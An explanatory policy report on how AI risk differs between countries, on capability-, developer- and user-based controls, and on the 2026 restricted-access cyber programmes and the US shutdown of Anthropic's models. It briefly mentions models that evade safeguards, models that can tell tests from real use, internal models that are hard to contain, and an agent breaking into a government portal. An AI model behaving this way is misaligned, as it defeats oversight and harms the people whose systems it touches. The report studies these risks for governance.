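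But rich countries are also the best defended, since they can afford spare equipment and skilled engineers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an IBM study in which companies that made extensive use of AI and automation in security saved more than $2 million per data breach on average, though those companies may simply have been better run. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that automation need not make an economy less stable if there are backups, a variety of systems and people who oversee them.

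This objection is more convincing for attacks than for shared flaws. Good defenders can stop an intruder, but they may be using the same faulty model as the hospital they protect. The harm then depends on whether the hospital can still work without the model. A rich country could cope with a failure quite well if it pays for paper records and regular drills, but not if it has dropped them to save money.

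AI failures elsewhere can also harm countries that hardly use AI. Remittances, the money that migrants send home, make up about 25 percent of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and *The Jagged Global Economy* reports that more than 80 percent of that money comes from the United States. If an AI failure caused an American slump that cut remittances from the United States by a tenth, each country would lose about 2 percent of its GDP. Jackson similarly describes the worst futures as ones where countries without advanced AI are harmed by other people's systems and get no benefits to offset the damage.

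### Defences that depend on foreign models

Woodward and Rogoyski worry mainly that a dependent state could lose access to AI it needs for defence while attackers could still use AI against it. They argue that frontier models are becoming useful for protecting networks, and that a producer state can cut off foreign customers, as the United States did for a time in June 2026. Attackers could still use open-weight models, so the threat would remain while the dependent state became more vulnerable.

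Woodward and Rogoyski note that the fifty top-ranked models all come from the United States or China, so a dependent state has few alternative suppliers. They compare such states to "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old systems on small budgets and cannot use the newest defences even as attacks improve. Another government's decision could put a whole country in that position.

The danger is still mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions exploit basic security failings. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on basic security for critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than one spent on training a model.

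A dependent state could also build a fallback. Their estimates suggest that this is much cheaper than competing at the frontier:

| What the country buys | Rough cost | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Its own computers to run open or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A fallback if a foreign supplier cuts it off |
| A model adapted to its languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model | Services that foreign companies neglect |
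| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The ability to judge and operate models |
| Its own frontier models | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Much less dependence, though probably still on foreign chips |

Britain is following the cheaper approach. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030. Its supercomputer in Bristol, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining problem is mainly diplomatic, because no amount of domestic computing can guarantee access to American models.

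Poorer countries would find even the cheaper approach difficult. Downloading a model is free, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, and a government that cannot keep its hospitals' software up to date has better uses for the money those chips would cost.

The June withdrawal may also have been an exception. Washington restored some access within weeks, and American companies want foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse powers once they have tried them, but admit they are generalising from one case. They compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, which was enough to make Europe, an ally for decades, spend billions on its own system.

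### Countries at war

War can weaken a country's institutions and give it reasons to take more risks with AI. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not direct fights between great powers might contribute at least a tenth as much to catastrophic risk as wars between great powers. In 2024, 61 conflicts involving at least one state were active, the most since records began in 1946.

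Part of its answer concerns the permissions that people give AI systems:

1. A long war takes staff and money away from ordinary government.
2. AI can replace missing people in intelligence, coordination and decision-making.
3. A government under attack therefore gives AI more information, power and independence than it would in peacetime.
4. If the system pursues something its makers did not intend, these permissions let it do more damage.
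5. Fewer officials are left to notice and stop it.

Kempkey and colleagues consider this "plausible but context-dependent" and think it is most convincing in long wars. They also give several reasons why it might be wrong. A commander may distrust an unpredictable system when a mistake could lose a battle. AI might help the remaining officials keep better records and reduce corruption, which would strengthen the government. The argument also applies only if the warring parties can get very capable AI.

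If something went wrong in a war zone, outsiders would have trouble responding. They might not know what was happening or whether an AI system had caused it. Even if they did, there might be no one with both the legal authority and the safe physical access to shut the system down.

The researchers are much more confident about some dangers than others:

| Possible effect of more non-great-power wars | Their judgement | Strength of the evidence |
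|---|---|---|
| Great powers become more likely to fight each other | Likely as AI advances | The strongest of the three |
| Expected harm from catastrophic terrorism rises | "Likely or probable" | Moderate for skills that spread from war zones and for AI help with planning; low for AI help with coordination between groups |
| Expected harm from loss of control rises | Possible, with no numerical estimate | "Most speculative" |

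The paper uses the British intelligence scale, on which "likely or probable" means roughly 55 to 75 percent. That range is the researchers' confidence that the danger increases at all, not an estimate of how much it increases. They also do not estimate the risk from great powers' own wars, so they cannot say whether smaller wars contribute a tenth as much.

The researchers' best evidence on terrorism involves drones. Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020 and 233 in 2022. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, although the attacks were increasing before those reports. The researchers acknowledge that what has spread so far is human skill rather than knowledge of AI.

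### When a local disaster becomes a global one

Suppose an AI-assisted attack shuts down the power grid in one fragile state. Hospitals lose power, water pumps stop and food spoils. If the country doesn't have enough engineers or spare parts, the outage could last for weeks and kill thousands of people. Neighbours that buy its electricity might have blackouts too, but most of the world would be physically unharmed.

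Suppose someone releases an engineered pathogen in the same country. The first few deaths may look like deaths from an ordinary fever, and the nearest laboratory that could identify the cause may be a day's drive away. By the time anyone raises the alarm, travellers may have carried the infection to other continents.

The difference depends on how many further failures each failure causes on average. Call this number R. If R is below 1, a single failure leads to a total of

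1 / (1 − R)

failures, including the original one. At R = 0.2, which may be generous for a grid, the total is only 1.25. If R is above 1, the number keeps growing until something stops it. When every patient infects two others, the tenth round of infection has 1,024 new cases for each original one.

Slow detection matters very little in the first case but a great deal in the second. If a weak health system takes four more rounds of infection to notice a disease with an R of 2, it will face 16 times as many new cases per round when it begins to respond. Other countries then have to deal with a much larger outbreak, so a missing laboratory thousands of miles away may make a rich country less safe.

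The Federation of American Scientists compares COVID-19 with the NotPetya malware, which also copied itself around the world. The pandemic caused over $10 trillion in economic losses, about a thousand times the damage from NotPetya.

However, a pathogen released in a fragile state does not always become a global disaster. The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in late 2013, and authorities did not identify the virus until the following March. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with the body fluids of people who are already ill, so health workers could eventually contain it. A pathogen that spreads through the air before symptoms appear would be much harder to stop.

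Grid failures can also become a global problem without spreading from one grid to another. If the attack on the fragile state exploited a flaw in software that a hundred countries use, attackers could repeat it in all of them, and the fragile state would be an early victim.

Alliances could turn a local war into a global one. Kempkey and colleagues estimate the chance of this by multiplying the probabilities of three steps. Once a war has begun, great powers must take opposite sides, the fighting must escalate into a direct clash between them, and efforts to calm it must fail. If each step happened one time in ten, one local war in a thousand would lead to a war between great powers. No local war did so during the Cold War, which the researchers attribute to crisis management that sometimes barely worked. They worry that faster weapons and AI-generated disinformation could leave leaders less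 time and less reliable information.

Of the weaknesses described here, slow detection of outbreaks has the clearest link to global catastrophe. A shared failure in a very large automated economy could also do worldwide damage through trade and finance, though a recession is a much smaller disaster than a pandemic. Wartime permissions could lead to a global loss of control, but this link is speculative. If a dependent state lost access to a model, the harm would usually be limited to that state, unless many states lost access just as an attack was spreading between them.

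When the harm stays in one country, unequal vulnerability is a question of fairness. A disaster that kills a million people is just as terrible if it does not cross a border, and the victims may have had no say in the decision that put them at risk. But reducing the risk of global catastrophe and treating countries fairly will sometimes mean spending money in different places.

### Measuring the difference

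Gandhi and colleagues propose a way to measure how well a country could cope with AI-related attacks. They sort the evidence into three groups:

- **Vulnerability** covers existing conditions, such as the population's health, the quality of public services and how much people rely on digital services.
- **Coping capacity** covers the immediate response, such as emergency crews, medical stockpiles and how quickly organisations install software repairs.
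- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term improvements, such as training security specialists and screening orders of synthetic DNA.

A test of this approach on Australia, using public data, suggested that the country might benefit from larger stockpiles, better training and checks on purchases of dangerous materials. But it could not show whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. The Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' readiness for epidemics, was useful because it publishes detailed scores, but no cyber security index with usable detailed scores was found.

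For cyberattacks, a researcher could combine such scores with the exposure estimates in *The Jagged Global Economy* to find countries with high exposure and poor readiness. This would not work for pandemics, because a virus can kill people in a country where nobody uses AI. It would be better to compare how quickly each country can detect an outbreak and how many travellers leave the country each day.

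The health index has a mixed record of predicting deaths from COVID-19. In 2019 it ranked the United States first and Britain second out of 195 countries, and both then had high death rates. Better-prepared countries did tend to have fewer excess deaths once researchers adjusted for the age of each population and for uncounted deaths, although earlier comparisons had made the index look nearly useless. Preparedness probably helps, but a country with excellent laboratories can still make bad decisions. The index is therefore more useful for identifying missing laboratories than for predicting which governments will act in time.

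A cyber index is harder to test against past attacks because a country with good monitoring discovers more intrusions and may look less secure than one that never checks. Deaths and days of lost hospital care would be better measures than the number of reported attacks, since they are harder to overlook.

### Who should decide on a release

Developers usually decide when to release a model, sometimes under pressure from their own governments. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company widens access gradually so that society has time to adapt. The right amount of time depends on which society the company has in mind, since a month might be enough for an American bank but too short to help a Malawian hospital.

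When the likely harm would stay within a country, that country's government has the best claim to decide whether a model should be released there. It knows how short of doctors it is, and its people would get the benefits as well as the damage. Some governments would choose a riskier model than the developer's home country would accept. Others might not represent their people, particularly in a civil war, so a developer should not treat an official's approval as proof that a release is safe.

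If a model could help someone cause a pandemic, no country can accept the risk only for itself. The developer should plan for the countries that would be slowest to detect an outbreak, because their delay would endanger everyone. Whether to release a model's weights is also a single decision for the whole world, since nobody can keep a downloaded model out of one country. If an open-weight model's harms would be more local, it makes sense to add up the expected damage and benefits across all the countries it will reach, rather than assume they all resemble the United States or China.

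Giving every government a veto would be a poor way to do this, because one government could block a model that most others wanted, or demand payment for its consent. Even a few evaluators can be hard to coordinate. Bernardi and colleagues report that one reason cited for Britain's safety institute not getting models to test before release was the difficulty of working with institutes in several countries. Dependent states could reduce this problem by sharing one expert body to assess models for all of them, though developers would still need a reason to listen to it.

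Rich countries and developers could also pay to strengthen the places where a failure would do the most harm. Tran considers international compensation funds, like those for nuclear accidents, but warns that rivalry between states makes them hard to agree on. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should insure private companies against the damage their products do. The Federation of American Scientists adds that resilience should not excuse risks that a developer could have prevented.

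Paying for disease detection avoids most of these difficulties. A laboratory in a poor country protects both that country and the countries that pay for it, and funding it doesn't require agreement about who was at fault. It would also detect natural outbreaks, so the money would still save lives even if AI never helped anyone make a pathogen.

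## Controls matched to capability, developer and user

A laboratory that detects outbreaks is useful whichever model an attacker used, so a government can pay for one without judging particular models. Rules on AI itself usually need that judgement, because precautions that make sense for a model that could help design a pathogen would be absurd for one that tidies up holiday photos. The case for differentiated controls goes like this:

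1. A few models and uses carry most of the catastrophic risk.
2. One set of rules for all AI would be too strict for most of it, too weak for the dangerous part, or both.
3. Regulators can tell in advance which cases are dangerous.
4. Therefore the strictness of a rule should follow the risk.

The first premise is truer of misuse than of accidents. Only very capable models can do much to help someone build a biological weapon, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. But they also point out that an attacker who corrupts a model that hundreds of millions of people rely on could cause enormous disruption, even if the model has no dangerous abilities of its own.

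A legislature could try to avoid the second premise with one flexible rule, such as a duty to take reasonable care, which requires more of dangerous projects without listing them. But developers and courts then have to decide which projects are dangerous, and courts usually do so after the harm has happened. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the legal theorist Frederick Schauer's example that a speed limit of 55 is much easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", although some people drive safely at 60. Regulators likewise need a measurable proxy that roughly tracks danger.

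The greater the potential harm, the more accurate the proxy must be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that strict controls cost $10 million per model. Exempting the 980 harmless models saves $9.8 billion. If each dangerous model that is missed causes $5 billion of expected harm, the savings exceed the harm when the regulator misses one model, but not when it misses two. If the expected harm is $500 billion, as it might be for a model that could help cause a pandemic, the chance of missing even one must stay below about 2 percent for the savings to exceed the expected harm.

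The third premise is therefore weakest where the stakes are highest. A regulator can partly make up for this by applying strict controls when in doubt, since mistakenly applying them to 50 harmless models would cost only $500 million.

### Counting the computing

Most frontier AI laws use training compute as a proxy for capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why this once worked well. Most of a model's ability came from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of text. Using more compute at that stage reliably produced a better model, and pretraining required so many scarce chips that regulators could see who was doing it.

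In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which did better the longer it ran. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Training after the first stage once took about 1 percent of a model's computing, but by 2025 observers put it at 10 to 20 percent.

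Caputo suggested that pretraining might be running out of good data. Even if that was wrong, compute thresholds are a flawed measure of capability, because a developer can improve a model in later training, or let it think for longer, without adding much to the total compute that the law counts.

That total is also hard to define. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, it may be unclear whether the repeated work counts. The same is true of the computing another model used to write practice problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to settle these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another even if both laws set the same threshold. A fixed threshold will also cover more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, leaving a small regulator less time for the dangerous ones.

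The EU can designate a model below its threshold, but Caputo expects the threshold to matter most in practice because it is the only clear-cut part of the test.

### Counting the money

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. In their illustrative text, the law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products change constantly and can suddenly become risky if the bank's procedures fail. Regulators can approve a drug once because it stays the same after it leaves the factory.

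This approach covers dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might let a spy steal a new training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might own one model that is very capable of acting autonomously and another with extensive knowledge of pathogens. Each might pose a tolerable risk until somebody connects them. Companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would have to update the trigger less often. A trigger based on research spending would also cover the low-revenue labs that escape the revenue test in California and New York.

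The rule has an obvious gap in that it doesn't cover small developers. It misses a lab that spends $50 million and has one very good idea, and somebody who downloads an open-weight model and spends a few thousand dollars removing its safeguards. This gap is a good reason to agree with Ball and Ramakrishnan that the kind of regulation they propose should not be the only kind. The gap will widen if dangerous abilities keep getting cheaper.

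### Testing the model

Capability tests measure something much closer to the danger. They can prove that a model is able to do something, but they are less good at showing that it can't, because a poor result may only mean that the evaluators did not bring out the model's full ability.

A model's capabilities depend heavily on its scaffold, the software and tools around it. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), researchers improved their scaffold over five versions against the same target. It found all nine flaws they were looking for with human help, but none on its own. An evaluator who ran only the unaided test might have called the system harmless. The aided test probably overstates the system's capabilities, though, because the researchers had months to tune it to that target. Poor results are even harder to trust if the model can distinguish a test from real use.

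Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two further problems. Dangerous abilities may appear during training, before anyone can test for them properly. And if finding a dangerous ability brings strict controls, a company has a reason not to look for one. Compulsory tests by outsiders would remove much of that incentive, but lawmakers would then need a criterion other than dangerous abilities to decide whose models must be tested.

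### Checking the user

A company can also offer one model on different terms to different people. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an attack on a published software flaw. A verified defender can get the model to write one for testing a repair, but only the Cyber version will run it against a live system.

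These programmes have to check many people. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools. Suppose that 100,000 apply, 100 of them are criminals, and the checks correctly classify 95 percent of each group. The company would turn away 4,995 honest applicants and admit five criminals. Other defences might limit the harm from five more well-equipped hackers, but five people with help to build a pathogen could be far too many.

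Identity checks don't reveal what users intend, and thieves can take over a verified account. Checks also reduce users' privacy somewhat. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that the company could store scans of identity documents and templates of users' faces. Verification also doesn't help when the agent itself misbehaves. OpenAI itself was using the model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, so the user's identity was already known.

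### One model under four rules

Consider an invented model called Heron, from a start-up that specialises in finding software flaws.

| Rule | Threshold for strict controls | Heron | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations | 8 × 10²⁴, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ including the computing used to write practice problems | Depends on the definition |
| Developer's spending | $1 billion a year | $400 million | Light |
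| Capability | Completes half of a set of simulated attacks | 10 percent with basic tools, 60 percent after specialists work on it for a month | Depends on the evaluators |
| User | No verified identity or authorised purpose | 3,000 verified security teams, plus the start-up's own staff | Light for all current users |

Only the month-long test shows that Heron is dangerous, and neither of the first two rules clearly requires anyone to run that test. If a company that spends $20 billion a year bought the start-up, Heron would immediately come under strict controls, even though the model had not changed.

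The rules work better in sequence. A regulator could use low thresholds for computing and spending to decide which models need a serious test, then use the result to decide how strictly to control the model and who may use it. Testing costs much less than full controls, so its threshold can be far lower. A spending threshold of $100 million would have covered Heron.

### The restricted-access programmes of 2026

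AI companies tried user-based controls on a large scale in 2026, without a law requiring them to. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. In biology, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announces a restricted model for drug discovery.

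| Programme | First users | Main terms | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations | Defensive work on their own and open-source software; up to $100 million in credits | About 150 more organisations in June; open applications in October |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (May) | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Stronger identity checks, secure accounts, monitoring for misuse | OpenAI expected to widen access as verification improved |
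| GPT-Rosalind (April) | Qualified business customers in the United States | Research with a clear public benefit, safety oversight, approved users only | Eligible organisations worldwide from September |

OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, so the early version was hardly more capable than the ordinary model. Mythos Preview reached a new level of ability, and the public could not use it.

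*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses public records of software flaws to measure what Glasswing achieved. Compared with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude, companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and still repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 percent, mostly because companies disclosed more flaws while the number exploited did not change. The programme therefore seems to have helped defenders without giving attackers new targets, but the study does not show that attacks became rarer. Mosk also could not see whether users installed the repairs.

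Limiting early access to frontier AI can exclude organisations that defend against cyberattacks. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) asks who counts as a defender when early access goes to companies as large as Amazon and Apple. Even ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks petitioning Anthropic for access. Other organisations lobbied for two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) suggests that middle powers could offer data or energy in return for access, but a country short of both would struggle to do so.

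Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, makes the objection for Africa. None of the members Gorsky could identify was an African government, company or university. The Financial Times' list for the June expansion, as relayed by IDM, also included no African country, though Anthropic would not confirm the list. In the latest national counts, from 2023, Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals and the United States had 482,985. A model that lets one person do a team's work is most valuable where there are so few cybersecurity professionals.

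Anthropic's principle for choosing partners was reasonable, since repairs to widely used software protect people everywhere. It estimated that, for most of the June group, a major attack on the partner could affect more than 100 million people. But only a few African countries have that many people, so a national power company there would rarely qualify by that measure.

Africa also benefits less from the repairs than it might seem. Gorsky reports an estimate that Huawei built 70 percent of the continent's 4G networks, and Huawei could not use Mythos to search its own equipment for flaws. A rule meant to keep the model from China may therefore have left Kenyan or Ethiopian phone networks less safe than they could have been. Independent researchers made up for some of this. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch,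 and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

In October Anthropic met much of the objection, at least on paper. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

- Defense Access is open to individuals as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.
- Red Team Access, for authorised attacks that test a system's security, is limited to 75 people per organisation and requires evidence such as professional certificates.
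- Specialized Access, for high-risk tests of systems such as power grids, is limited to 25 people. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

A hospital security team in Nairobi could probably use the first tier, if it has the staff. But it would have had a head start of only about a month before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in British tests. The first Glasswing partners had more than seven months. A foreign team testing its own country's power grid may also need the US government's approval to use the top tier, although Anthropic says that most infrastructure defenders do not need that tier.

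A closed rival caught up much sooner than Moonshot. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* notes that on 30 April, about three weeks after Glasswing began, the UK AI Security Institute reported that another developer's model had scored 71.4 percent on expert cyber tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos. That developer could also restrict its model. To use such a short period well, companies need to choose and check the defenders before the model is ready.

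### Models that stay inside the company

Access tiers cannot control a developer's own use of its model. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

If a law's duties began at release, a company that withheld the model its staff feared most would avoid most of those duties for that model. Withholding it may still be right, since this prevents misuse by the public, but the model could still escape or be stolen. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe how a flaw could spread inside the company if staff used a misaligned model to train its successors or to watch for intruders.

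Rules based on the developer fit this problem best, because the regulator knows which companies to watch before a particular model exists. Such a rule could take effect when a company's staff first let a model act on real systems, and require the company to contain the model, record what its agents do, and report to the regulator. These requirements would slow research, which matters most in a close race.

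*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further, proposing identity checks, logging and revocable access for the most capable systems, and a ceiling of capability above which nobody should build or deploy a system. The ceiling would cover internal models, but someone would have to predict from an unfinished model that the finished one would exceed it, which is the hardest form of the third premise.

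### What countries need to agree on

Some of these controls work well even if every country sets its own, while others fail as soon as one important country opts out. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for governments to act together: harm may cross borders, companies may move to avoid a rule, some governments may lack the capacity to regulate, and incompatible national systems may interfere with one another.

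They applied these factors to nine policy areas. International action had strong benefits for oversight of computing providers, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols and content provenance (records of where a piece of media came from). The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and reducing bias.

Applying the same four factors to the controls discussed here gives roughly these answers:

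| Control | Do countries need to agree? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Yes | Few governments can run them, and a missed danger crosses borders |
| Oversight of companies that rent out computing | Yes | Developers can rent elsewhere, as Chinese companies did in Malaysia |
| Containment during internal use | Yes, but mainly the producer states | An escaped agent can do harm abroad, and only the host country can inspect the lab |
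| Minimum user checks for the most dangerous abilities | Yes | An attacker will choose the provider that checks least |
| Exact compute and spending thresholds | No, if each country's rules lead to tests of every dangerous model | Different numbers can catch the same companies |
| Rules on AI in schools, hiring or clinics | Mostly no | The harm is mainly local, and countries have different needs |

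The tenfold difference between the European and Californian compute thresholds therefore matters only if a dangerous model falls between them and nobody tests it. A difference in user checks is more serious, because overall protection depends mostly on the weakest checks.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a common compute threshold, above which auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management. The audits seem likely to stay useful longer than the threshold. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts how the Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit, which the treaty did not forbid. The two countries agreed on better wording in 1979. Twelve years is a long time in AI, so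 a treaty would do better to set a fixed purpose and let a technical body revise the thresholds.

Even a well-worded international agreement has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists long negotiations, less national sovereignty and fewer chances to learn from different approaches. Common technical standards might avoid some of these problems. *Position* (2026) argues for a shared, machine-readable way to describe AI risks, because one country may now class a system as low risk while another classes it as high risk. It warns that expensive standards could shut out small companies and poorer countries. If the standards were cheap to use, Malawi could rely on tests of a model done in London and still decide for itself whether its hospitals should use it.

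## Controls that treat countries differently

A government can group countries, rather than models or users, and give each group different access to the same technology. The United States tried a very blunt version of this on 12 June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

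On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury secretary after Amazon's researchers got Anthropic's Fable 5 to point out software flaws despite safeguards meant to prevent this. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the US government had never before enforced export controls against access to a running model. Until then, foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export.

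Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Someone familiar with the company told *Fortune* that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

The order cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Officials gave their reasons through the press. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that White House adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials also reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group was already using Amazon's technique, though it was unclear why. The White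 House had also threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave Mythos to a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing the threat (*They screwed us*, 2026).

Anthropic disputes most of this. A source close to the company says Anthropic told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Anthropic also repeated Amazon's experiment on other models, and several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, foreign attackers could still use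 a Chinese model to do everything Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, despite the directive.

The government relented in two steps. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

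On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help test them. Access still differed between countries after the controls ended, because foreign Glasswing partners had to wait for Mythos 5.

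### Sorting people by passport

With several months' notice, Anthropic could probably have checked its customers' passports, but this would not have identified everyone who used the models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that many people reach a model through other software. For example, an American company's coding tool might automatically send requests to Fable 5 when an Indian engineer in its Ohio office uses it. Under export law, giving a foreigner access inside the United States can count as an export. The company would therefore have to know the nationality of everyone whose work passed through the tool, and of everyone directing an agent that called the model.

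Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. The nationality test would have admitted an American criminal but excluded British hospitals, which one member of parliament said had been using Fable 5. Within two weeks the government had switched to approving organisations together with their foreign staff, which is much closer to the user checks that Anthropic and OpenAI were already running.

The ban on foreign staff could have done more lasting harm. Frontier labs rely heavily on foreign researchers, and Shamir (2026) argues in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that keeping the ban would have been close to telling Anthropic to stop developing models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the ban to persuade many Chinese-born researchers to return to China.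 If they did, China would have gained some of the people who know how to build the capability the rule was meant to keep from it.

Shamir thinks it plausible that US officials wanted to stop Fable 5 for Americans as well as foreigners, and used export controls because they were available. This fits American law, since no federal statute lets an agency recall an unsafe model. A government that can act only through trade law will tend to respond to a safety problem by restricting foreigners.

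### What allies learned

European politicians reacted angrily to the shutdown. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Mathilde Velliet, an analyst quoted in Ifri's *Trump's Anthropic Crackdown Sets Off AI Alarms for US Allies*, said the shutdown had made real a risk that everyone outside the United States had been thinking about.

The practical damage was small. Shamir points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available and was comparable to Fable 5 for most purposes, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their services. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was better off without models with such weak safeguards.

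The damage to trust could last much longer. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares the episode with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. His administration later made large reforms, but the EU's highest court still struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. Kerry counts about 135 publicly funded "sovereign AI" projects in 46 countries as of 2026, many of which began before June.

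Distrust could raise catastrophic risk by leading allies to train frontier models of their own, which would create more laboratories where something could go wrong. It could also make it harder to carry out most plans for controlling AI by country, because those plans need the allies' help. The machines and materials for making advanced chips come mainly from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and the June directive shut out the citizens of four of those five countries.

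### Five ways to sort countries

| Design | Mechanism | Who pays most | What happens to hold-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered chip rule | The United States puts each country in one of three tiers for buying advanced chips | Countries in the middle tier, and American companies that lose sales | They have nothing to join; Washington decides their tier |
| Certified jurisdictions | An international body certifies countries that oversee AI properly | Exporters in uncertified countries, and their customers | Members refuse their AI-related goods and may refuse them chips |
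| Secure Chips Agreement | Only countries that pass international checks may import the best chips | Chip importers with weak AI rules, and chip makers | They get no new chips until they comply |
| Conditional safety treaty | Auditors examine large models and can pause their development | Frontier developers, so mainly American and Chinese companies | Members offer incentives to join |
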